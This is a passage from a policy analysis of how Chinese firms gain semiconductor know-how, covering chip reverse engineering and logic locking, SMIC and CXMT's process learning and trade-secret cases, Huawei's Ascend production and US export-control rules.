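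The floor plan shows how much space the designer gave to memory, arithmetic and the connections between them. This is useful to an experienced team that has to make the same choices.

Small blocks may be the most attractive targets. The circuits that exchange signals with memory chips, for instance, are hard to design and take up only part of the die. Their performance depends partly on the exact layout, which the images show. But a company using another foundry would have to redo that layout.

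A company with a complete netlist of an AI chip could in principle build an equivalent. But it would have no tests for checking its changes, and the design would be several years old by the time the product was ready. A company working from photographs would also be much slower than Hygon was with AMD's help, and without the original programming tools, its customers would have little software to run.

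There seems to be no public case of a Chinese company building a competitive modern processor from images of a foreign one. This is weak evidence, because a company that had done so would be unlikely to announce it. The technical difficulties are a better reason to think that buyers of AI chips learn much less about design than licensees do.

Export limits can do little to stop Chinese laboratories from learning what a finished chip reveals. An analyst needs several samples of a chip, or perhaps dozens if many attempts fail. Caps on sales restrict China's computing power, but thousands of H200s have already reached Chinese companies, and any Chinese laboratory that wants one to take apart can very probably get one.

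### Logic locking and camouflaging

Designers can make a circuit harder to copy. Logic locking adds gates that work correctly only with a secret key, which the designer loads after manufacture. A simple version puts a gate in a wire, and one bit of the key determines whether the gate passes the signal on or inverts it. Someone who copies the circuit without the key gets a chip that gives wrong answers. Camouflaging uses cells that look alike under a microscope but do different things, so an analyst can't tell whether a cell is an AND gate or an OR gate.

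These defences are much weaker against someone who owns a working chip. *FuncTeller* (Han, Shayan and colleagues, 2023) explains that an attacker can feed chosen inputs to the chip and compare its outputs with those of the copied circuit. Each comparison rules out some of the possible keys, and software can choose inputs that rule out many at once. The same approach can identify camouflaged cells.

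Efe and colleagues found that unknown keys and disguised cells stopped their AI method from recovering the original design, but rearranging the gates without changing what they do didn't stop it at all. They assumed an attacker with no working chip to test, such as a dishonest foundry. A company that has bought the chip can test it, so it is in a stronger position.

A stronger defence is to leave part of the circuit out of the silicon. The designer puts in a block of programmable logic, called an embedded FPGA, and loads its function from a file after manufacture. Photographs of the block show only a regular grid of blank lookup tables. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has funded two projects that use this idea.

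Han and colleagues attacked such blocks using only their inputs and outputs. Trying every combination of inputs is infeasible. Ibex, a small open-source processor they tested, has 1,386 inputs and therefore 2¹³⁸⁶ possible combinations. But in practical circuits, the combinations that switch an output on tend to be close to one another. Their method, FuncTeller, finds some of these combinations, explores their neighbours and guesses the rest. Its average accuracy was above 85%. On Ibex it reached 91%, compared with 57% for the best earlier method.

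FuncTeller can show an analyst roughly what the hidden block does, which may be enough to guess the rest. It does not produce a working copy, since a processor that gave wrong answers for 9% of inputs would be useless as a product. The attacker needs access to the chip's internal test connections. A designer can protect these, but researchers have broken several such protections.

Locking and programmable blocks also take up space and power, possibly too much for the fastest parts of an AI chip. They are easier to justify for a small, valuable circuit in a military system. A commercial designer probably gets more protection from the size of its chip and from releasing new chips quickly.

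### The law on taking chips apart

American law lets competitors copy a chip's layout to study it and use what they learn in an original layout, but originality is a matter of degree. In 1992 an appeals court upheld damages of about $25 million against AMD for infringing the rights of a smaller company, Brooktree, partly by copying the layout of a memory cell. AMD had produced extensive records of its own engineering work, but the jury wasn't persuaded that its layout was original.

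China revised its rules in 2026, with effect from 15 October. Article 37 of the State Council's *集成电路布图设计保护条例* (2026) also permits anyone to copy a protected layout solely for evaluation, analysis, research or teaching, without permission or payment, and to use that analysis to create an original layout. A company that independently arrives at an identical layout may make and sell it. Article 7 excludes ideas, processes, methods of operation and mathematical concepts from protection.

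China protects a chip layout only after it is registered, and the registration office refuses any layout that went on sale anywhere in the world more than two years before the application. Foreign designers could easily miss this deadline. Nvidia released the A100 in 2020, so unless it applied by 2022, Chinese layout law would not stop anyone from copying that chip's layout exactly. Protection lasts ten years from the application or the first sale, whichever came earlier, and ends in any case 15 years after the designer finished the layout.

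The revision added punitive damages for unlawful copying, according to China IP Law Update's *China’s Revised Circuit Layout Design Regulations Cover Photonic and Quantum Integrated Circuits* (2026). A court can now award up to five times the normal amount for serious and deliberate infringement. Third parties can also ask the office to cancel a registration, which could help a company accused of copying.

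Article 53 lets China take countermeasures against countries that discriminate against it in protecting layout designs. But *China Revises Regulations on the Protection of Layout Designs of Integrated Circuits* (2026), by the American technology trade group USITO, finds no new export controls or technology transfer requirements in the decree.

Layout rights are a modest obstacle for a Chinese company that wants to learn from an American chip, since it would usually have to redraw the layout anyway. China's Supreme People's Court confirmed in 2020 that reverse engineering a lawfully acquired product does not infringe a trade secret, which is also the law in the United States. Patents could be a greater obstacle, because a company that lawfully analyses a chip and finds a patented circuit still needs a licence to build it wherever the patent is in force.

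## How much a design is worth without manufacturing know-how

A company with a complete chip design still needs a factory that can make the chip with few defects. Engineers call the share of working dies the yield, and a simple formula gives a first estimate of it:

Y = exp(−A × D)

A is the die's area in square centimetres, and D is the average number of fatal defects per square centimetre. If defects land at random, Y is the chance that a die has none.

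For an AI chip with an area of 6 cm², a factory with 0.1 defects per cm² would get a yield of exp(−0.6), or 55%, and a factory with 0.5 would get exp(−3), or 5%. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 90 dies of this size, so with the same design, the first factory would get about 50 good chips from each wafer and the second would get four or five.

Designers can reduce these losses by using smaller dies, since defects ruin a much smaller share of them. They can also include spares, because AI chips consist largely of repeated units and the faulty ones can be switched off. Nvidia sold the A100 with 108 of its 128 processing units switched on. The second row below assumes that repeated units cover 70% of the die and that the chip is still usable with up to three of them faulty.

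| Die | Yield at 0.1 defects per cm² | Yield at 0.5 defects per cm² | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 cm², no spares | 55% | 5% | 11 |
| 6 cm², up to three faulty units allowed | 83% | 34% | 2.4 |
| 4 cm², no spares | 67% | 14% | 5 |
| 1 cm², no spares | 90% | 61% | 1.5 |

Spares take up silicon and slow the chip, and they don't help with a defect in a part that the chip has only one of. Real defects tend to cluster, which makes large dies yield somewhat better than the formula predicts. But producing a large design in a bad factory is still expensive for its owner, and lowering D takes process know-how.

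### How SMIC learned its processes

SMIC, founded in Shanghai in 2000, acquired process know-how by licensing it, hiring engineers and, according to a California jury, misusing TSMC's trade secrets. TSMC first sued in December 2003, alleging that SMIC had hired more than 100 of its employees and asked some of them to bring confidential information. In a January 2005 settlement, SMIC agreed to pay $175 million over six years and the companies licensed each other's patents until the end of 2010, but TSMC did not license its trade secrets.

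TSMC sued again in August 2006, saying that SMIC was still using those secrets. In November 2009 a jury found that SMIC had misused 61 of the 65 trade secrets in dispute. The two companies settled within days, before the jury had considered damages. SMIC agreed to pay $200 million, on top of the $135 million it had already paid, and to give TSMC about 8% of its shares. SMIC's founder, Richard Chang, resigned as chief executive. SMIC kept its factories and most of the engineers who had learned to run them.

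By then SMIC also had a lawful source of more advanced technology. In December 2007 IBM licensed its 45-nanometre process to SMIC. A process licence usually includes the order of the steps, the target dimensions, the electrical behaviour of the transistors and help from the licensor's engineers. The licensee still has to adjust hundreds of steps on its own machines, because even two machines of the same model behave slightly differently. SMIC earned little from the 45-nanometre process until about 2012. In 2012 it made another agreement with IBM, on 28-nanometre technology. In 2015 it was producing 28-nanometre phone chips for Qualcomm, which had helped it develop the process.

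To develop its next generation of manufacturing technology, SMIC formed a research company in 2015 with Huawei, Qualcomm and the Belgian research centre imec. In 2017 it hired Liang Mong-song, a former research director at TSMC who had since worked for Samsung. TSMC had accused Liang of passing its secrets to Samsung, and Taiwan's highest court had barred him from working for Samsung until the end of 2015. SMIC started 14-nanometre production in late 2019, two years after he arrived.

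No foreign company is known to have licensed a 7-nanometre process to SMIC. In 2022, TechInsights identified SMIC's 7-nanometre process in a bitcoin-mining chip that had been on sale since July 2021, and said that initial images suggested the process was a close copy of TSMC's. A teardown can't show how the two processes came to be alike. SMIC could have developed a similar process with help from former TSMC employees, advice from equipment makers or its own study of TSMC's chips. No court has ruled on how the similarity arose.

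A cryptocurrency-mining chip is an easy test of a manufacturing process because it is small, repetitive and contains little memory. The first public evidence that SMIC could make a full processor at 7 nanometres was Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone, released in 2023.

| Process | Leading foundry in volume production | SMIC in production | Delay | Known foreign help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45/40 nm | 2008 | About 2012 | 4 years | IBM licence |
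| 28 nm | 2011 | 2015 | 4 years | IBM agreement, Qualcomm |
| 16/14 nm | 2015 | 2019 | 4–5 years | imec, Qualcomm |
| 7 nm | 2018 | 2021 | 3 years | No licence known |

SMIC's delay was shortest for the process that nobody had licensed to it, as one would expect if its engineers had kept what they learned on earlier processes. But this comparison is rough, because it dates production from the first chips on sale and ignores yield and volume. SMIC is much weaker on both at 7 nanometres than it was at 28.

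### How CXMT learned to make memory

Manufacturing know-how matters even more in memory chips. A DRAM chip, the main memory in computers, is mostly one tiny cell repeated billions of times, and the hard part is manufacturing that cell. CXMT, founded in Hefei in 2016, is now China's leading DRAM maker.

CXMT traces its technology to Qimonda, a German memory maker that went bankrupt in 2009. In 2019 it said it had obtained more than ten million of Qimonda's technical documents, and that December it licensed the patents from their new owner, Polaris Innovations. By then CXMT was already producing chips on what it called a 19-nanometre process, about three years after it was founded. Qimonda's most advanced process had been 46 nanometres, several generations older. Qimonda's files could have given CXMT a good cell design and taught its engineers a great deal, but they could not have contained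 instructions for manufacturing at 19 nanometres.

South Korean prosecutors say that much of the recipe came from Samsung, which spent 1.6 trillion won (over $1 billion) developing the first 18-nanometre DRAM process, completed in 2016. *"100% 삼성 것"... 중국 유명 반도체회사, 이런 식으로 제품 만들고 있다* (Chae, 2026) relays the fullest account of the case, from the newspaper JoongAng Ilbo. CXMT offered Samsung engineers at least twice their salaries after tax. Investigators found that one of them, Park, copied process information by hand onto 12 pages of a notebook in September 2016, before he left Samsung. CXMT's first recipe had been poor. After Park joined, the company quickly completed a 615-step recipe and hardly changed the order of the steps afterwards.

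Investigators looking into another leak discovered the case in 2022, when they found photographs of the Samsung recipe on a server. Prosecutors have since charged ten people. Park is believed to be in China and is the subject of an Interpol notice.

The courts have established part of this. Kim, who ran CXMT's first development team, was sentenced to seven years in prison and fined 200 million won, according to Digitimes' *Ex-Samsung executive sentenced for alleged 18nm DRAM tech leak to CXMT*. An appeal court reduced the prison term to six years, but in February 2026 the Supreme Court sent the case back because the lower court had not ruled separately on acquiring the secrets, using them and passing them on. In April, another former Samsung employee, Jeon, was also sentenced to seven years. According to Reuters' *Former Samsung Electronics researcher jailed for leaking chip technology to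 Chinese firm* (2026), the court ruled that the leaked data were a "national core technology", a legal category with special protection.

Jeon denied everything at his trial but told the appeal court in September that he was "100% certain" the recipe was Samsung's. He inferred this from CXMT's 2018 order, worth 1.5 trillion won, for all the machines for a production line at once. He said no company would do that without a recipe that was sure to work. Jeon had worked on equipment budgets at Samsung, so he was well placed to judge the order, but he was not a process engineer.

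Most of the other defendants say that they didn't know of any theft and that former Samsung engineers developed the process from their combined experience and memory. How much of a recipe people can remember matters well beyond this trial. ZDNet Korea's *항상 주변에 삼성·국정원이 있는지 확인하라* (2026) covered a hearing on 1 October at which a defendant, apparently Jeon, changed his evidence. He had argued at the trial that engineers could reconstruct the recipe from memory, but now said he thought this was impossible. He also said he had only suspected a leak from Samsung, which is hard to reconcile with being 100% certain.

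Prosecutors told the same hearing that CXMT's recipe grew from 536 steps to 615 after it hired a specialist in implanters, the machines that fire charged atoms into silicon. This suggests CXMT had most of a recipe before that specialist arrived. Park's notes would have had to fit about 51 steps on each page, which leaves room for the order and a few settings but hardly for everything a factory needs. CXMT most likely needed both the notes and the people, who could recognise a wrong result and knew what to try next.

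Even with that help, production took years. Chae dates CXMT's mass production of 18-nanometre DRAM to 2023, seven years after Samsung developed the process and Park made his notes. CXMT had made 19-nanometre chips in 2019, but in smaller numbers.

Equipment makers were another source of know-how. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) attributes CXMT's rapid progress to strong Chinese engineers, to recruits from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, and to suppliers such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron, which taught CXMT parts of the process. A machine usually comes with a proven starting recipe and help from the supplier's engineers, so export controls on equipment also restrict this teaching.

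CXMT may now be moving beyond the technology it took from others. *CXMT's new DRAM tech to test Korean memory makers' dominance* (Nam, 2026) reports that CXMT plans to launch a server memory chip by the end of 2026 with cells a third smaller than the industry standard, so that 50% more would fit in the same space. Samsung and SK Hynix are still only planning this kind of cell, and their shares fell by 7% and 10% after the announcement. Industry officials pointed out that nobody had confirmed CXMT's yields, customers or shipments. A working product would be strong evidence that CXMT's engineers can develop their own process.

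### Huawei with and without TSMC

Huawei is the best available test of what a design is worth on its own, because it designs AI processors, called Ascend, and has had them made in both good and bad factories. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, McGuire says that design was never Huawei's problem. Its first Ascend 910, made by TSMC in 2019, could perform 256 trillion 16-bit operations per second, against 125 trillion for Nvidia's best chip at the time, the V100. In 2020 American rules cut Huawei off from TSMC. By McGuire's account, Huawei made no more AI chips until 2024, and the ones it made then were substantially worse.

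Some of those later chips also came from TSMC. Huawei ordered them through an intermediary, and Epoch AI (2026), a research institute that tracks AI hardware, identifies it as the Chinese chip designer Sophgo, which has denied any dealings with Huawei. The Institute for Progress (IFP) puts the number of dies at more than two million, and Patel and colleagues put it at more than 2.9 million. Epoch AI puts the total price at roughly $500 million, or about $170 per die at the higher count.

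Those dies supported nearly all of Huawei's AI business for two years. According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend processors in 2024, most of them with one die, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 had two. That comes to about two million dies. TSMC could have supplied all of them, although SMIC made some.

The TSMC-made chips also allow a rough comparison between Huawei's and Nvidia's designs on the same class of process. Huawei's Ascend 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres, each performing about 390 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Nvidia's A100, also made on a 7-nanometre TSMC process, performs 312 trillion with 826 square millimetres. Huawei's design therefore performs about 55% more operations per square millimetre. The A100 is several years older and uses some of its area for functions that Huawei left out, and peak speed is a poor guide to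 how fast real programs run. Even so, these figures give little reason to doubt that Huawei's engineers can make good use of a 7-nanometre process.

A Chinese designer may also be able to use TSMC lawfully. Xiaomi has its phone processors made there, and in 2025 it introduced a 3-nanometre chip that reviewers found competitive with the leading phone chips. Huawei has designed phone processors for longer, but it has to use SMIC's less advanced processes. Patel and colleagues believe Huawei has continued to get some other products, including a 5-nanometre server processor, from TSMC through shell companies, despite new American checks on foundry customers.

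A government that relies on a chip designer having no good factory therefore has to keep the designer out of every good factory. One lapse gave Huawei enough dies for two years of production, and Huawei could exploit the lapse quickly because its design was already finished.

### Huawei's output in 2026

Huawei's supply of TSMC dies was due to run out in 2026, making that year the first real test of what Huawei can do with Chinese factories. Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend processors in 2026, nearly double the 800,000 it made in 2025. Nvidia will make about 5.9 million chips, and they are much faster, so the total computing power of Huawei's processors will be less than 4% of Nvidia's.

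Memory is the main limit this year. AI processors usually use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked DRAM dies. Chinese companies imported about 13 million HBM stacks before American controls took effect at the end of 2024, enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs. According to Patel and colleagues, seven million of those stacks arrived in the month between the announcement of the controls and the deadline.

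| Chip | Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Only 16% of these processors would use Chinese HBM, and even that share may be too high. In late November, Downing (2026) reported in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese maker was producing HBM in volume yet, and that Huawei doesn't name the source of the HBM it uses. The 950DT was also not due until the last quarter of the year.

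Huawei's designers have worked around part of the HBM shortage. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues predicted that without more foreign HBM Huawei would make fewer than a million Ascends in 2026, and they considered slower memory unsuitable for leading language models. Huawei designed the 950PR around slower memory and intends it for the stage in which an AI model reads a user's input, which needs a lot of arithmetic but less memory speed. The 950PR accounts for half of Epoch AI's estimate and most of the difference between the two forecasts. KrASIA's *Huawei plans to double chip output in 2026* had reported a target of 600,000 910Cs, so Huawei seems to have changed its mix of products as well as its volume.

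SMIC's yields are low, but they probably aren't what is holding Huawei back this year. SMIC doesn't publish them. In an example from Epoch AI, Huawei's 137 mm² Kirin phone chip yields 70%. That implies 0.26 defects per cm², so an 800 mm² die would yield 12%. At the same defect density, the dies in the 910C would yield 18%, which is within the 10% to 30% range McGuire used in his calculations.

Huawei has responded by making its dies smaller. The 950 has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, which would have a yield of 35%, twice that of the 910C's dies. A wafer has room for about 140 of them, so SMIC would get around 50 good dies, or 25 processors, from each wafer. The 1.07 million 950s in Epoch AI's estimate would need about 43,000 wafers, not counting packaging losses. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have capacity for 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, or 720,000 a year,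 so the 950s would use about 6% of that capacity. If the yield were 10%, they would use about a fifth.

SMIC is also slow. JP Morgan estimates that it takes eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend, against about three months for similar chips at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware. Long cycles tie up money and slow down learning, since engineers have to wait longer to see whether a process change has worked.

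### When design, process or equipment is the limit

Epoch AI's figures show that processors are likely to account for a larger share of Huawei's gap with Nvidia by 2028. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei can get from Chinese makers, and Nvidia's chips deliver 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte. Together, these differences give Nvidia's output nearly 200 times the computing power of what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. By 2028 Epoch AI expects the memory gap to shrink to 11 times as CXMT expands, while the gap in computing power per gigabyte grows to 9 times. The combined gap would still be about 100 times, but the processors themselves would account for about half of it on a logarithmic scale.

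Those processors will be weak mainly because SMIC can't buy the extreme-ultraviolet machines that TSMC uses to print the finest patterns. Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese versions until after 2030. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process Nvidia uses for its newest chips. A 6 cm² die designed for TSMC would need roughly 12 cm² at SMIC, and lithography machines can't print a die much larger than 8.5 cm². Huawei plans to get around this limit by stacking layers of circuits, but the first Ascend built that way isn't due until 2030. Until then, design files for Nvidia's newest chips would be of little direct use to a Chinese foundry.

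Huawei won't easily make up for the difference by producing more chips. McGuire calculated that it would need about 200 million processors to match Nvidia in 2027 and, on generous assumptions about yield, 11 million wafers to make them. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC's advanced capacity to reach 80,000 wafers a month in 2027, or less than a million a year. McGuire's main assumption, that both companies would make only their best chips, is unrealistic, but a more realistic one would have to reduce the number of wafers needed more than tenfold to bring it within SMIC's capacity.

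Process know-how is the limit when a company has suitable machines but can't yet run them well. SMIC was in this position after IBM licensed its 45-nanometre process to it, and so was CXMT before it recruited engineers from Samsung. Companies eventually solve this problem by gaining experience and hiring engineers, which usually took three to seven years in the cases above. Equipment and its makers' support are harder to replace than know-how, and Fujian Jinhua had to stop production without that support.

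Design matters most where Chinese factories already work well. SMIC has made 28-nanometre chips for more than a decade, and even its 7-nanometre process gives tolerable yields on small dies. A good processor core for one of these processes can reach a product within a couple of years, as Hygon's did at GlobalFoundries. Old licences are therefore worth most for phones, cars, industrial equipment and ordinary servers, and much less for the large AI chips that American policy mainly targets.

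## What US export rules cover: products, technology and past transfers

A Chinese company benefits most from an old foreign chip design when the supplier keeps helping and a good factory makes the chips. US law can restrict both by regulating activities such as shipments, training sessions and production runs, but it doesn't make it illegal for an engineer in China to know how a processor works. The Export Administration Regulations, enforced by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), have separate entries for products, software and technology, and special rules for certain buyers, foreign factories and American citizens.

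### How BIS classifies a chip and its technology

BIS gives every item on its control list a code that starts with a digit for the field (3 for electronics) and a letter for the kind of item (such as A for products, D for software and E for technology). The most powerful AI chips are in 3A090, and the technology for developing or producing them is in 3E001. Ordinary server processors are usually in 3A991. An exporter can send those to most Chinese customers without a licence, but needs one to send them to military users or for use in a large supercomputer.

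Under the legal definition, technology can take any form, including a design file, a manual, a conversation or something a visitor sees in a laboratory. Development includes every stage before mass production, from design research to testing prototypes, so an engineer's explanation of why an earlier version failed could be controlled technology, just as RTL could.

The main entries cover only technology that is "required" for a controlled item, meaning the part peculiarly responsible for reaching the controlled level of performance. A method for keeping thousands of arithmetic units supplied with data might qualify if a chip needed it to reach the TPP threshold, but a general course on writing Verilog would not. Required technology stays controlled even when the customer wants to use it in a slower, uncontrolled product.

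A note to the definition is important for old licences because it treats a modified design as a new item, and the information needed for the modification as technology for that new item. If a supplier lawfully delivered a core in 2016 and its engineers now want to help the licensee improve it, they have to check the improved core against today's list, because the earlier clearance doesn't cover the new work.

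### When sharing information counts as an export

Emailing a controlled design file to China, or letting someone there download it, is an export. Explaining the file to a Chinese engineer in the United States is also an export, unless the engineer is a permanent resident or has a similar protected status. Passing it on to China from a third country is a re-export, because American technology stays under American jurisdiction wherever it is. The regulations treat speech and documents alike. If the technology were controlled and under American jurisdiction, lessons like those Imagination's architects reportedly gave would need the same permission as the written material.

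In January 2009 BIS advised that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and it repeated this in 2014. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law firm's summary, BIS took a similar view of foreigners using software on an American server, as long as they couldn't download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. In principle, a Chinese designer could therefore run a program this way without the supplier exporting it, though the results might contain controlled technology. The November 2026 rule narrowed this exemption for large amounts of computing power.

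The regulations don't cover published information, except for some encryption software and files for printing firearms. Information counts as published once anyone can get it without restrictions on passing it further, for example in a library, at an open conference or on a public website. Patents, ordinary university courses and research that the researchers intend to publish are also exempt. These exemptions apply however useful the information is. An American company needs a licence to give a Chinese customer a controlled core design, but anyone can download the RISC-V manual or a core whose designers have put its code online.

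These exemptions cover much of what a young engineer needs to know. The knowledge still restricted is mostly what the earlier cases suggest is most valuable, such as unpublished code, test suites and a supplier's accumulated experience. The law therefore covers roughly the right knowledge, but only while someone is still transferring it.

### Arm's cores and Arm's chip

Export rules can treat a chip very differently from its design, as Arm's dealings with China show. In December 2022 the Financial Times reported that Arm would not license its Neoverse V cores, its fastest server designs, to the Chinese internet company Alibaba because it had concluded that the American and British governments would not approve. In 2026, however, Arm offered customers in China a finished server processor containing Neoverse V3 cores, which are newer and faster than the ones Alibaba could not license.

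The obstacle in 2022 was probably an entry called 3E002, which is much older than the controls on AI chips. Britain has the same entry, because both countries take part in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that coordinate their export lists. Among other things, 3E002 covers technology for a processor core that can deliver more than four results per clock cycle when calculating with 64-bit decimal numbers. A V3 core has four vector units, each wide enough for two such numbers, so it delivers

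4 × 2 = 8 results per cycle.

The Neoverse N2, which Alibaba used in its own server processor in 2021, has only two of these units. It delivers exactly four results, and Arm could license it.

No such limit applies to the finished chip. BIS judges that mainly by its TPP, which for ordinary processors is low. Suppose a chip has 128 V3 cores running at 3 gigahertz, and each core can do 128 multiply-and-add steps per cycle on 8-bit numbers. That makes 49 trillion steps a second, and

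TPP = 2 × 49 × 8 ≈ 790.

The AI-chip limits start at a TPP of 1,600, so a processor like this would be an ordinary 3A991 product. Arm could sell it to most civilian customers in China without a licence.

| | Licence for a V3 core | Finished chip with V3 cores |
|---|---|---|
| What the customer gets | Design files and support | Computing power |
| Measure that matters | Results per cycle in one core | TPP of the whole chip |
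| V3 result | 8 | About 790 for 128 cores |
| Limit | 4 | 1,600 |
| Licence for most buyers in China | Needed | Not needed |

This distinction makes sense on the knowledge view, because a buyer who images Arm's chip will learn far less than a licensee who has the RTL and the tests and can consult Arm's engineers.

It is harder to defend on the computing-power view. The same cores do the same work whoever put them on the chip, and a Chinese cloud company that wants fast servers may be happy to buy them ready-made. The limit in 3E002 also does not depend on the number of cores, so it applies equally to the design of a four-core chip for a car and that of a 200-core server processor. The limit is now rather low, too. If the published speed of Hygon's C86-5G is right, each of its cores delivers about 16 results per cycle, twice as many as a V3. Chinese engineers can apparently already build cores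 of this width, although the United States and Britain are still withholding Arm's particular design and teaching.

### Memory on its own and inside an H200

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024). HBM has its own code, 3A090.c, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS's December 5, 2024, Chip Controls*. That code doesn't cover memory that a manufacturer has already packaged with a processor if the combined product is mainly for processing. BIS classifies that product as a processor. A Chinese company therefore can't buy a stack of HBM separately, but it can buy an H200, which contains six stacks, if the seller has a licence.

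The roughly 600,000 H200s in storage in Hong Kong in November 2026 contain about 3.6 million memory stacks, more than a quarter of the 13 million that Chinese companies imported before the memory controls took effect.

If computing power were the only concern, the policy would be backwards. A memory stack brings China about 70% more computing power in an H200 than in Huawei's Ascend 910C. The H200 has a TPP of 15,832, or about 2,640 per stack, while the 910C has a TPP of roughly 12,480 and needs eight stacks, or about 1,560 per stack.

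The policy makes more sense if the aim is to hold back Huawei, since memory is the main limit on Huawei's output in 2026. Loose memory stacks would let Huawei finish more processors, improve them and win customers. The stacks in an H200 are of little use to Huawei because they would be difficult to remove intact. This aim fits the White House's hope of keeping Chinese buyers on American chips. The policy would then be limiting Huawei's production rather than its knowledge, since a buyer can learn about as much from a stack in an H200 as from a loose one.

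### The Entity List and the foreign direct product rule

Most of the control list restricts exports by item, but the Entity List restricts them by recipient and covers even items too ordinary to have their own entry on the control list. The supplier of an uncontrolled core can suddenly lose a customer this way, as AMD did when BIS listed Hygon. Published information remains exempt, so even a listed company can read patents and use RISC-V.

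The list covers only the organisations it names, and the Congressional Research Service describes several ways Chinese companies have made use of this. Huawei, which BIS had already listed, sold its Honor phone business in November 2020, and Honor could then deal with American suppliers as a separate company. In September 2025, BIS added some firms for supplying controlled equipment to SMIC, which was already listed. The memory maker CXMT was not listed then and could still buy American equipment.

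On its own, the Entity List would also do little about chips made in Taiwan or designs written in Britain. The foreign direct product rule extends American jurisdiction to some items made abroad. It generally works in three steps:

1. A foreign company uses certain American technology or software to make something, or uses a factory whose essential equipment comes from American technology.
2. BIS treats the result as subject to American rules, although it may contain no American parts.
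3. If it is the kind of product the rule covers, or is for a buyer the rule covers, the foreign company needs a licence from Washington.

Nearly every advanced chip meets the first condition, because designers rely on American EDA software and foundries rely on American machines. In 2020 BIS used the rule to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei. BIS later applied versions of the rule to makers of AI chips, including the 13 Chinese organisations, Moore Threads and Biren among them, that it listed in October 2023. Another version, issued in December 2024, initially covered 16 organisations connected with advanced chipmaking.

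The direct product rule can cover design files as well as chips. If Imagination used American EDA software to write a new GPU core for Moore Threads, the core would probably need an American licence, even if every engineer were British. Foreign products can also fall under American jurisdiction if they contain enough controlled American content, usually more than 25% by value for exports to China. But the direct product rule is more powerful, because it depends on the tools used to make a product instead of the product's contents.

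Since October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted people too. American citizens, permanent residents and companies need a licence to support the production of advanced chips at Chinese factories, even if they bring no controlled technology with them. This rule would not have covered the Korean engineers who went to CXMT or the Taiwanese engineers who went to SMIC, unless they also held American citizenship or permanent residence. In January 2025 BIS found that its definition of an advanced memory chip left out some advanced chips. It had taken the size of an 18-nanometre DRAM cell from an industry roadmap, but actual cells were larger, so it raised the limit on cell area from 0.0019 to 0.0026 square micrometres. The change extended the restrictions to more memory factories.

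### What happens to knowledge already in China

| Rule | Knowledge lawfully transferred earlier | Later help | Manufacture abroad | Sale of the resulting chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology entries | No, but passing on American files may need a licence | Yes, if the technology is controlled | No | No |
| Entity List | No | Yes, for listed companies | Only with the direct product rule | Sales to a listed company, not its own sales in China |
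| Foreign direct product rule | No | Often | Yes, if the foundry uses American tools | Some chips made outside China |
| Restriction on Americans | No | Yes, by Americans at advanced factories | Only in China | No |

New export rules apply to activity after they take effect, and BIS sometimes also exempts shipments already in transit. Its January 2025 rule let goods en route on 31 January arrive under the old terms until 3 March. Morrison Foerster reports a similar 30-day exemption in the November 2026 rule.

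A lawful export doesn't permit every later use of a design file. American technology remains subject to US export rules in China, and giving it to another company there counts as an in-country transfer. Hygon would probably need a licence today to give AMD's original Zen files to a Chinese AI company, whatever the rules were in 2016. BIS would be unlikely to notice such a transfer. Engineers who change jobs are even harder to regulate, because nobody can separate the controlled technology they remember from their ordinary professional skill.

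A chip that Hygon makes from those files might still count as a direct product of American technology. A new core designed by engineers who learned from Zen is much less likely to count, because the regulations define a direct product as the immediate product of a technology, and an engineer's later work is several steps removed. The American claim to a company's products weakens as the company learns more from a licence and copies less.

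BIS has the most influence over past transfers when the technology needs something new to keep working. Design software, for example, usually needs a new licence key every year or so, and the December 2024 rule made clear that BIS also controls the keys for controlled software. A program installed on a Chinese server in 2020 may therefore stop working if the supplier can't export the next key. RTL needs no such key, so a licensee can open it for as long as it has a copy.

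In May 2025 BIS told EDA suppliers that they needed a licence for sales to China. It withdrew the requirement in July, after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare-earth magnets. The government can therefore cut off later help, but it may want to lift such restrictions in exchange for other concessions.

The November 2026 rule is more retroactive than most, but only for chips, not for knowledge. Its limit on remote access applies to chips already in data centres, even if the present owner had no part in the original export. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies on a large scale have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. The Bureau of Industry and Security warns that those that don't may "face future export restrictions", so even this threat concerns later shipments. Morrison Foerster calls some of the bureau's statements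 about earlier data-centre arrangements contestable, which suggests that companies may challenge them.

The position changes if the original transfer was illegal. General Prohibition Ten forbids people to buy, sell, finance, service or use an item if they know that someone broke the rules in supplying it. In May 2025 BIS said that Huawei had developed its Ascend chips in violation of American controls, and warned that using them would also break the rules. A company outside China has to take that warning seriously if it wants to keep its American suppliers. BIS has no such grounds for acting against Hygon's early processors, which were made under a licence that AMD says the government had cleared.

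### The 2025 foundry rule

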